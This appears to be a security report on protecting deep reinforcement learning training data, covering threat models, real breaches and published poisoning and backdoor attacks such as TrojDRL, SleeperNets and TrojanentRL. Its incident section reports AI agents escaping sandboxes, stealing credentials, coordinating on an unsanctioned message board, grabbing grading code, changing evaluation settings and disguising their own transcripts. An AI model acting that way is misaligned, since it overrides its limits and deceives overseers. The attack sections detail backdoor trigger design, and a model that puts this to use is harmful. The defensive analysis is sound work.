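# Securing the training data of deep reinforcement learning agents: encryption, access control and recurring checks

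## What data does a deep reinforcement learning agent learn from, and who could reach it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, to maximize the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which lets the agent work from raw inputs such as camera images. Developers have used the technique to build programs that beat professional Go players, to train robot controllers, and to do much of the later training of today's language models.

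In a survey of security and privacy in the field, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot looking for an object on a grid. The robot can move up, down, left or right. Moving down earns a higher reward because it brings the robot closer to the object, while the other three moves earn a low reward because there are obstacles in those directions. The robot has no map, only a record of the moves it tried and the reward each one earned.

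A transition is a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from one run of a task.

Suppose a firm trains warehouse robots this way from 1,000,000 transitions, on machines rented from a cloud company. Each state is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, which takes 7,056 bytes at one byte per pixel, so a million states take about 7 GB. The next state needs no second copy because it is already stored as the state of the following transition. Each action takes one byte and each reward takes four. The rewards, which determine what the robots learn to do, total 4 MB, less than 0.1% of the data.

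The image size comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learned seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its agent saw the last four frames at once, while the warehouse robot sees one. *Virtual Replay Cache* (2021), which works out the memory needs of a similar Atari system, also counts one byte per action, and states take up nearly all the space in that system too. A real warehouse camera would produce bigger images, so states would take up an even larger share.

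### How a transition becomes an update

DQN's network estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, plus some random ones so that it keeps exploring. To learn from a stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$, the algorithm computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then nudges the network to shrink the squared gap between $y$ and $Q(s,a)$. The stored reward goes straight into the target: add 1 to it, and the target for that action rises by exactly 1. Mnih and colleagues also cut every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so in their system one flipped sign turned the best immediate result into the worst.

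DQN stores its transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples from it during training. Neighbouring frames of a game look much alike, and learning from them in order works badly, so each update uses 32 transitions drawn at random from the latest million. With one update per step, as in the published algorithm, training uses each transition about 32 times on average before newer ones replace it. DQN can hardly do without the buffer, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that disabling replay severely worsened performance.

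Other algorithms use a rollout buffer, which holds fresh trajectories only until they have been used to update the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, makes several updates from each set of trajectories and then discards it. A thief who breaks into a rollout buffer therefore finds much less data than one who breaks into a replay buffer. The short storage time does little to stop someone who can alter the data as they arrive, because every record still passes through the buffer.

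### From the robot to the checkpoint

A small experiment can do all of this inside one program, but larger systems spread it over many machines. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, used to train an agent that chooses data rates in mobile-phone networks. Programs called actors each run a copy of the policy in simulated networks. Each actor saves its transitions in a local buffer and sends them in batches to the replay memory, which is split into several shards, often on different machines. A learner, running on a graphics processor, samples a training batch across the shards, updates the policy and periodically sends the new weights back to every actor. All the parts run at the same time.

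The same work describes a version for live networks, in which base stations gather experience from real traffic and send it to a central learning engine that can run in the cloud. Those records include individual phones' signal strength, device type and surrounding cells. Similarly, the warehouse firm's robots send camera images out of the building and over a network to someone else's computer.

*Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021) describes a central data store, built at DeepMind and Google, that handles up to thousands of connected clients and can act as either a replay buffer or a queue for fresh data. Some of its design choices, made for speed, matter for security. The rules that decide which items to sample or delete cannot inspect the items' contents, so they cannot skip an implausible record. Clients can also change an item's priority, a number that may set how often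 training samples it. Someone with that permission could make a chosen transition count for more in training without changing its contents, at least until the learner recomputes the priority.

Training data is also copied to disk. Reverb can save its entire contents as a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a crash. In *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for deep reinforcement learning, the replay buffer holds a million frames by default and takes up more checkpoint space than anything else. The compressed buffer was 4.3 KB for one agent playing Pong, whose screen is mostly empty, and 1.2 GB for another playing Yars' Revenge. A thief could likewise compress the warehouse's 7 GB considerably before copying it out, so watching for large outgoing transfers may miss the theft. Training logs usually record scores and errors, and sometimes whole trajectories for engineers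 to replay. A single image from one robot may end up in the robot's local buffer, the replay store, a training batch, several checkpoints and a log.

### Offline datasets, preferences, tasks and graders

If the firm trains only on the million transitions it already has, it is doing offline reinforcement learning, which means training on a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories with no new interaction. The 7 GB dataset is then an ordinary file that people can copy, sell or download from a stranger.

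The reward comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the agent's work. Where no formula can score the work, developers often ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. These comparisons are indirect training data for the agent because they shape the reward, which shapes the policy.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, sort the data behind current language-model agents by what checks the agent's work. A program can check an answer, for instance by running code or verifying a proof. An environment, such as a simulated website or a software repository, can show whether the agent left things in the required state. For medical advice or safety, a judge has to apply written criteria, and the judge's instructions become part of the data. Li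 and colleagues call the reward channel a data object because rule-based checkers sometimes reject a right answer in an unexpected form, superficial cues can sway model judges, and for work with software tools even the time limit and the package version need to be recorded. A stored reward is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the grader produced it.

In the warehouse, the grader might be a short program that awards a point for each delivered box and subtracts one for each collision. It would be tiny compared with 7 GB of images, but anyone who can edit it can control every later reward without opening the buffer.

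### How these data differ from a fixed image dataset

Much of the research on protecting training data assumes a fixed dataset, such as a folder of labelled photographs, that is complete before training starts and that the network cannot change. A replay buffer changes throughout training, and the agent's own behaviour affects what it contains. Actors write to the buffer while the learner reads from it, so a copy taken for an audit is out of date by the time the auditor has finished examining it.

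The data that actors write depends on what the agent has learned so far. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so samples from the left-hand side dominate its training data. If the best action switches to the right, the data switch as well. Replay reduces this effect by mixing old experience with new, but does not eliminate it. A bad record can therefore do harm beyond its own update, because an agent with a slightly different policy visits different states and collects different data.

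Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, point out that defenders of ordinary machine learning mainly detect tampering by looking for a shift in the distribution of the training data. In reinforcement learning, exploration shifts the distribution even without tampering, so an alarm triggered by every shift would constantly raise false alarms.

Rewards are also harder to check than labels. A person can see whether a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat, but can't tell from a picture of an aisle whether turning left there deserved a reward of 0 or 1. In chess, an example from Behzadan and Munir, there may be no reward until the game ends. An offline dataset is easier to guard than a live buffer because it doesn't change, but its rewards are no easier to judge by eye.

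### What needs protecting, and from whom

Security engineers usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For training data, confidentiality means only people and programs with permission can read them. Integrity means nobody has changed, added or removed records without permission. Availability means the data are there when they are needed for training. Behzadan and Munir define the same three terms for the agent as a whole. Confidentiality means its reward function, training settings and policy stay secret, integrity means it learns and acts as its designers intended, and availability means it can train or act when required.

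Availability gets the least attention, perhaps because most research happens in simulators. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) describes a system whose replay server loses its contents when interrupted, but the actors quickly refill it. The experiments used up to 360 actors playing Atari games. Ten physical robots, each recording one transition a second, would need about 28 hours to replace a million transitions, and the firm would have to run the warehouse on an unfinished policy in the meantime.

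Five parties might get at the firm's data without permission, or go beyond the permission they have.

| Party | Way in | Could read | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Network links, stolen passwords, the robots' surroundings | Unencrypted data in transit; stored data after a break-in | What the cameras and sensors pick up; stored data after a break-in |
| Supplier | Simulators, code libraries, datasets, task environments, graders | Whatever its code handles, if the code can send it out | The states, rewards or records that its product generates |
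| Insider | A work account | Buffers, checkpoints, logs and grader code within the account's permissions | The same, where the account can write |
| Cloud operator | Control of the rented machines | Memory and disks, unless encryption or special hardware shields them | The same |
| The agent itself | The actions it takes in training | Any file its environment leaves open | Its own future data, always; other files if nothing blocks it |

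An outsider can add false data to the buffer without breaking into a computer. Behzadan and Munir note that if the reward depends on the distance to a destination as measured by GPS, false GPS signals produce false rewards, which the system then stores. Blinding a camera with a laser during training similarly corrupts the stored states. Reading the data can also be easy. Lei and colleagues warn that systems that learn to set drug doses often collect and transmit patients' health data as plain text.

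A supplier may have access to only part of a transition. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states, while the user's own code calculates the reward. A dishonest developer of such a simulator can't see or alter rewards. Even without that access, Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Keeping rewards from a supplier is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't rule out backdoors.

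An attacker can get in through code even when the data are clean. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) traces an agent from public source code through added components, training and packaging to deployment. Outside code enters in the first two stages, before the firm has recorded anything. Vyas and colleagues put their backdoor in a rollout buffer, where it survives retraining from scratch for as long as the firm keeps using that component. Developers tend to use buffer code without reading it, partly because small edits can ruin training.

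Sometimes the customer supplies what the agent learns from. *Bait* (2026) considers companies that sell reinforcement learning as a service, where the customer provides the task environment and the reward function, and the provider runs the training. The customer cannot change the training code, but it can train away the model's safeguards by mixing harmful tasks, and rewards for completing them, with ordinary ones.

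Insiders and cloud operators can see the most training data. Rathbun and colleagues regard direct access to a replay buffer as a demanding assumption, since an attacker often needs malware that can reach the training machine's memory. That is fair for an outsider, but the operator of a rented machine already controls the hardware that holds the memory, and an engineer at the firm may need write access to the buffer to do the job. An attacker with direct access can also read whole trajectories before deciding what to alter, while one working through the simulator has to decide before knowing what comes next.

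The agent itself may be able to reach the data, because some agents now act by running code. *The Missing Half* (2026) examined the sandboxes that developers use to isolate untrusted code when they train such agents. Some sandboxes allow network connections and access to local files by default, and several open-source training projects had no sandbox. Developers may also loosen the restrictions deliberately to give the agent the tools it needs. If the grader or the stored rewards are among the files the agent can access, an agent seeking reward could find them without an outside attacker's help. A warehouse robot that can only steer and lift can't access these files, though it still influences its training data by choosing which aisles its cameras record.

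## How has this kind of data been reached without permission?

In at least three recent cases, intruders have reached the machines or companies that hold agents' training data. Criminals took over clusters running Ray, software that many developers use to run reinforcement learning across several machines. A tampered software package led to a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody has confirmed the theft of a replay buffer in any of these cases, so they are better evidence of how intruders get near such data than of what intruders do with it.

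### Ray's open job interface

Ray runs pieces of a Python program in parallel on a cluster, a group of connected machines. Its reinforcement learning library, RLlib, runs many actors alongside a learner, so one Ray cluster may hold the policy, the buffers and the reward code. A developer starts work by sending the cluster a job, which is a command for it to run. For years the interface that received these jobs required no password, so anyone who could connect to it could run any command. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this as CVE-2023-48022.

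Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, did not consider the lack of a login a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, and Anyscale expected them to put the cluster on a closed network and control access there. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) quote its guidance: "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Many users never built the closed network. Because Anyscale saw nothing to fix, they had no corrected version to install, though Ray has since gained a token-based login.

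Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, a security firm that sells a product for detecting such attacks. Oligo disclosed the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024, after seeing attacks from late 2023. It reported that the intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and copied data out of running AI workloads. The 2025 retrospective doesn't give the number of victims who lost data. It is also unclear about the scale, describing thousands of servers as compromised in one passage and thousands as exposed in another.

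Oligo found the second campaign in early November 2025, and it may have started in September 2024. The attackers mainly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they took only about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid their use of graphics chips from Ray's monitoring. They also shut down rival miners on the same machines. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also used hijacked clusters to find new victims and to flood websites with traffic. On 5 November, GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the account that distributed their malware. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

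The confirmed theft of data in this second campaign was of passwords. The attackers took credentials that gave full control of a database behind a working product. Cloud keys, source code and trained models also lay within their reach on some machines. One server had access to a shared drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as everything the company had done for several years. They show that the archive was exposed, but not that anyone copied it. (They also say it would unpack to petabytes. That would take compression of more than 4,000 to one, which is hard to believe.)

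Press coverage tends to omit this distinction. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, for example, lists whole repositories of source code and models among the things the attackers took.

The figure of 230,000 counts the Ray servers that anyone on the internet could find in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and they don't give a count of victims. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

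Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the harm was stolen computing power and how much was stolen data. Going by the documented evidence, most of the harm in 2025 was stolen computing power, with some password theft. Theft of models and datasets was possible but unproven. Oligo said that data had left live workloads in 2024 but did not say how much.

I would expect this evidence to understate data theft, though, because mining is much easier to spot.

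Mining keeps processors busy for weeks, whereas copying the warehouse firm's 7 GB over a gigabit connection would take about a minute. One of the attackers' remote connections stayed open for 22 hours. An intruder who can submit jobs may also be able to change a buffer or a reward function, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not include altered training data among the harms they describe.

### The second Ray flaw

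CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw, undermines the advice to keep Ray on a closed network. It affects developers who run Ray on their own machines and browse the web in Firefox or Safari. A malicious web page could get the browser to pass commands to Ray, so the attacker needs no direct connection to it. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0.

NIST's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the official record of the flaw, dates from 26 November 2025. Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged that a successful attack would have total impact, but that only a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works) existed, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). VulnCheck, a security firm, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593*. CISA added it to its own catalogue on 17 August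 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, The Next Web reports.

CISA's listing confirms that somebody has used the flaw in a real attack. It doesn't identify the victims or what they lost, and it marks any use in ransomware as "unknown", so it doesn't help establish whether attackers were after computing power or data. A firm that waited for CISA's warning before updating would have acted five months after VulnCheck's.

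### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write tasks, model answers and grading criteria for AI laboratories. This material determines an agent's reward, so it can reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model. A supplier like Mercor may also hold material from several competing laboratories.

Mercor was breached through LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers published tampered versions of it that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was among the thousands of companies affected. An extortion group then claimed to have taken 4 TB of Mercor's data.

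Mercor's first statements confirmed the incident, but not that 4 TB of data had been stolen or what the data contained. The figure came from people who wanted payment and so had a reason to exaggerate. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor anyway, while OpenAI reportedly continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had been exposed. A data supplier can therefore lose business over a claim of theft before it is verified.

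### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, cut off from the internet and from each other. They escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

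OpenAI confirms in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read private dataset rows and copied some of them into public datasets, where others could have found them. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets and nothing else belonging to customers. Judging by their names and files, these datasets probably related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, which would make them evaluation material rather than records from which a policy was learning.

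The agents reached OpenAI's own systems too. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a computing cluster and access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secret keys. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that five agents changed evaluation settings that day and retrieved private grading code. The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that some internal data was exposed to the public internet, while OpenAI says only that the agents potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. It also says the incident did not affect customer data.

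An agent also tampered with software for a test, CyberGym, by replacing a trusted copy in one of OpenAI's internal stores with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

#### Why the agents wanted it

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got them. OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, had instead described agents intent on stealing test solutions (OpenAI, 2026).

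The grader is the main target, but agents have also falsified their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. A false transcript may hide cheating in an evaluation. If the same thing happened in training, where the transcript is the trajectory, the false entries could go into the data that the next policy learns from.

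Evaluation and training were not firmly separated here, since OpenAI's sandbox service handled both. During training runs in May, agents had already left each other messages and reached the internet without permission. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training at that time. OpenAI's chronology doesn't establish that the model learned the behaviour during training, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

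#### How the companies found out

According to OpenAI's chronology, staff noticed parts of the agents' activity several times, although The Indian Express writes that the agents went on for two months without anyone realizing what they were doing. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. Responders took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

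Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own systems and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The following day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside the company. A day later they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its breach, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

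The evidence is better for Hugging Face than for OpenAI's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The evidence for that compromise comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI models used to analyse the transcripts were often swayed by the agents' reasoning.

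California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had inadequate safeguards and lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. No court has tested those allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure is not a count of successful attacks.

### Which protection was missing

Ray's job interface had no login, and the exposed clusters lacked the closed network that was supposed to make one unnecessary. Anyscale left this protection to its users, many of whom assumed that the software's defaults were safe. Encrypting the disks would have done little, because an intruder's commands ran on the same machines where the training program had to decrypt its data. An update that protected against CVE-2025-62593 already existed but had not been installed.

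At Mercor, nothing stopped a tampered package from running where it could collect valuable passwords. A company can reduce this risk by installing only package versions it has already checked, which might have kept this one out. It can also give each program passwords that give access to very little, which would have limited what the attackers could do with whatever the package collected.

OpenAI had sandboxes, network restrictions and monitoring. The sandboxes failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws, which is difficult to prevent entirely. The monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but no rule required the evaluations to stay shut down after such an alert until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since tightened its restrictions. At Hugging Face, the weak point was how much could be reached from a single compromised machine. The agents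 went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

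## What can someone who alters the data make the agent do?

No one showed that altered data had changed what an agent learned in any of those break-ins. The evidence on tampering comes from experiments, in which researchers have made agents drive into obstacles, stop abruptly or lose a game when a chosen pattern appeared. The agents otherwise worked almost normally.

Data poisoning means changing or adding training records to change what the trained agent does. Sometimes the result is a worse agent. A firm whose robots start delivering fewer boxes will probably notice within days and can go back to an older policy. A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent behaves well until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears.

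A ruined agent can look like a backdoored one if researchers test it only with the trigger present. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned from a fixed dataset. With the trigger appearing every ten steps, both attacks cut the robot's score to about 30. Without the trigger, the robot scored 1,941 under the paper's own attack, close to the roughly 2,000 an untampered agent earns, but only 951 under an older attack called BAFFLE. BAFFLE had mostly just ruined the agent, which any routine test would have shown.

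### How an altered record changes the update

The effect of altering a transition depends on which part the attacker changes. In DQN, a false reward shifts the target directly, while a false state or action makes the update change the wrong estimate. A false next state distorts the part of the target that covers later rewards. For example, if an attacker replaces the next state, a picture of a blocked aisle, with a picture of a clear one, the action that led there looks better, even though its recorded reward is true.

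PPO and related algorithms adjust the policy itself. Roughly, each record changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \big(R - V(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V(s)$ is an estimate of the total to expect from state $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ there. If the reward beats expectations, the action becomes more likely, and if it falls short, less likely. The state and action select which behaviour to change, and the reward sets the direction and size of the change.

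Since the update depends on a difference, raising the reward for every action achieves little. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) points out that if every action earned a high reward when the trigger was present, $V(s)$ would rise too and no action would stand out. The attack instead gave the target action a reward of +1 and every other action −1. Both values are normal in the games tested, so a check for out-of-range rewards would have found nothing.

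During live training, an attacker may also replace an action before the agent carries it out, which guarantees that the data contain examples of the target action. In an offline dataset, the attacker can edit the recorded action instead. Some agents learn only by copying recorded demonstrations, without rewards. Their networks learn to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, so only the states and actions are worth altering.

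### Why a tiny share of the data can be enough

Suppose a warehouse robot at a junction can take action A, which earns 0.5, or action B, which earns 0. The task ends after this choice, so future rewards don't matter. No reward can exceed 1. The firm has a million records of this choice, half for each action. DQN minimizes squared error, so its estimate for each action settles near the average recorded reward for that action.

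An attacker who wants the robot to prefer B changes a fraction $f$ of B's rewards from 0 to 1, the highest value allowed. B's average becomes

$$f \times 1 + (1-f) \times 0 = f,$$

so B looks better than A only once $f$ passes 0.5. The attacker has to falsify more than 250,000 records, a quarter of the dataset. (If rewards can go as low as −1, it is cheaper to spoil A's records instead, but that still takes just over a third of them, or about 17% of the dataset.)

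Now suppose the attacker picks a printed symbol that never appears in the warehouse and adds it to 250 of the stored images. In the records with the symbol, B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. No unaltered record contradicts this, because the symbol appears only in the attacker's records. Those records make up 0.025% of the dataset, and the robot still learns to choose A from the other 999,750.

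This arithmetic treats images with and without the symbol as separate cases, which a neural network doesn't do automatically. An image with a small symbol is almost the same input as the image without it, so the network needs a fair number of examples to learn the difference. Kiourti and colleagues found that smaller patterns required more altered records. The number of altered records may therefore matter more than the percentage. They altered 20,000 states out of 80 million (0.025%), which is eighty times the 250 in the warehouse example, so the example doesn't show that 250 would work in practice.

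The trigger also has to be rare, because unaltered records that contain it move the averages back toward their original values. When Zhao and colleagues tried a trigger based on a common, mid-range sensor value, Hopper's score without the trigger fell to 978. They think the agent confused ordinary states with triggered ones. The trigger they preferred uses readings that are each within their normal range but don't usually occur together, so a check that looks at one reading at a time would miss it.

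### From Atari to a real robot

Kiourti and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a deep reinforcement learning agent. They used six Atari games and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the screen. With the patch present, the agents chose the target action 99–100% of the time, and without it they scored about as well as normal agents. In Breakout, a backdoored agent shown the patch lost a life after an average of 24 frames, while an untampered agent shown the same patch lasted 723 frames. The attack was nearly as effective when the attacker could alter states and rewards but not actions, with the agent losing a life after an average of 26 frames.

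The same attack was less successful in a later test. Vyas and colleagues ran it on six games, and agents chose the target action 99% of the time in Pong, but 33% in Qbert and 27% in Breakout and Space Invaders. All four games were in the original experiments, so the original success rate evidently depends on details of the training set-up. It would be unwise to quote it as the rate to expect whenever an attacker alters 0.025% of the data.

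*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) explains one reason such attacks can fail. If a robot gets a false bonus of 1 for stopping at the trigger, but carrying on leads to deliveries worth 3, it will learn to carry on. A fixed bonus can also spoil ordinary behaviour, because the agent may learn a slow route that gives it more chances to collect the bonus. The SleeperNets attack changes the rewards after a trajectory is complete. It uses the trajectory to estimate the later rewards and adjusts the false rewards to cancel them out, so that in triggered states only the target action affects the agent's total.

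The best policy for the altered task provably takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also a best policy for the original task. The proof applies to a perfectly trained policy, which real training rarely produces. In simulated driving, robot navigation, stock trading and video games, the attack altered less than 0.05% of the data and succeeded more often than earlier attacks, without lowering the agent's ordinary scores.

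#### Choosing the trigger

Earlier attackers mostly picked their triggers by hand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, instead searched for the sensor reading that most affects the agent's choices and the value that works best. On nine simulated control tasks, agents trained with PPO took the target action 87–100% of the time, and their ordinary performance was 79–100% of the level the attack aimed to preserve. With A2C, another common algorithm, the attack succeeded only 54–74% of the time. (These figures come from the results table. The introduction gives higher ones for some tasks, such as 99.94% instead of 94.78% for a swinging pendulum called Acrobot.)

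The share of data altered varies because the attack adjusts how often it inserts the trigger during training. When the attack began at the start of training, the Hopper agent learned the backdoor quickly but never learned to hop. The improved version waits until ordinary performance levels off, so an inspection of early training data would find no tampering.

#### Offline datasets and demonstrations

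In the offline experiments, Zhao and colleagues altered 5% of the records, far more than in the Atari attacks. One of their targets was conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions unlike those in its dataset. Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, scored 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps. It still scored 3,166 when the trigger appeared every twenty steps, so an attacker would have to set off the backdoor frequently to do serious damage.

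The choice of records mattered a lot. Altering the 5% that a trained network predicted worst cut the Walker2d agent's score to 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps, while altering a random 5% left it at 2,972. Doubling the share to 10% cut the score with the trigger to 213, but the score without the trigger also fell, to 2,382. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to alter less data, which also makes the tampering harder to find by random sampling.

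An attacker can poison demonstration data without changing the recorded actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy a skilled driver in a car-racing game. They left every label correct but added a small red patch to 5% of the images in which the driver accelerated, or 2.31% of the dataset. When the patch appeared, the trained car accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a car trained on clean data. When the patch was absent, it scored 839, against 841 for the clean version.

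The backdoor's damage depended on when the trigger appeared. With 100 triggers at random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does no harm. With 100 triggers at moments when the agent strongly favored another action, the score fell to −4,732. The attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of harm.

#### A printed patch on the floor

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor where the camera will see it but can't control the laser readings, so the policy receives the same patch alongside different readings each time.

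The extra sensors gave the robot some accidental protection, but an attacker who planned for them could overcome most of it. Among older attacks, with 5% of training steps altered, TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of trials, SleeperNets in 21.3%, and BadRL, which concentrates on the most influential states, in 57.0%. Huang and colleagues trained with many variations of the patch and succeeded in 83.5%. When they used a single fixed patch, the attack's success rate dropped to 43.4%. Without the patch, their robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

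### TrojanentRL: a library that infects every new model

An attacker can also alter the code that stores the data, rather than the data directly. In TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues replaced the rollout buffer in a training program with a tampered version. This version works normally unless an image has a patch of white pixels in the corner, in which case it alters the observation and the reward so that training favours a target action.

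The camera, the grader and the main training script remain unchanged. An auditor who inspected the records before they reached the buffer would find nothing wrong, and inspecting them afterwards is difficult because the buffer soon discards them.

The attack altered 0.020% of the training samples in Pong and 0.025% in the other five games, or 16,000 to 20,000 samples over 80 million training steps. When shown the trigger, the agents took the target action 97% of the time in Pong and Seaquest and every time in Beam Rider, but only 23–31% of the time in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. The trigger still cut scores in those three games by 41%, 71% and 78%, so a trigger can evidently make an agent play badly even when the agent doesn't take the action the attacker wanted.

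Ordinary scores were at least 89% of a clean agent's in five games. In Seaquest they fell to 76%, which a careful owner might question. TrojanentRL's overall results are close to TrojDRL's in the same tests. BadRL did much better in Breakout and Space Invaders, where its agents took the target action 90% and almost 100% of the time. TrojanentRL differs from these other attacks in its persistence.

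A firm that suspects a backdoor would normally discard the policy and train a new one. If the tampered buffer is still installed, the new policy learns from altered records and acquires the same backdoor. Changing the network's design doesn't help, because the tampering happens outside the network. Vyas and colleagues argue this from how the attack works, and the reasoning is sound, but they did not test it by retraining a model.

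The firm can therefore break the cycle by installing a clean copy of the code before it retrains. If someone tampered with a replay buffer in the same way, replacing the code would not be enough, because the false rewards would remain in the stored transitions and in every saved checkpoint. The firm would have to discard those records or rebuild them from an untouched source.

Protecting the data therefore has to include protecting the code that handles them. A digital signature on the library, for instance, could reveal that somebody had changed it since its publisher approved it, though it couldn't show that the publisher was honest. (The same work describes an attack called InfrectroRL that edits a finished policy directly, which no protection of the training data would prevent.)

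### How much access do the attacks need?

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, distinguishes attackers who can interfere with the training process from those who can only poison the data. The boundary is unclear in practice, and the published attacks assume very different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach in training | What the attacker changes | What sets it off later |
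|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, TrojDRL | The exchange between agent and environment | States and rewards, optionally actions | Pixels in the corner of the screen |
| Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets | The training machine, including completed trajectories | States and rewards | A pattern in what the agent observes |
| Li and colleagues, TooBadRL | The training process and the current policy | States, actions and rewards | Chosen values in sensor readings |
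| Zhao and colleagues, CS-GBA | The dataset file | States, actions and rewards | Sensor readings that don't fit together |
| Kalra and colleagues | The dataset file | Images only | Pixels in the corner of the image |
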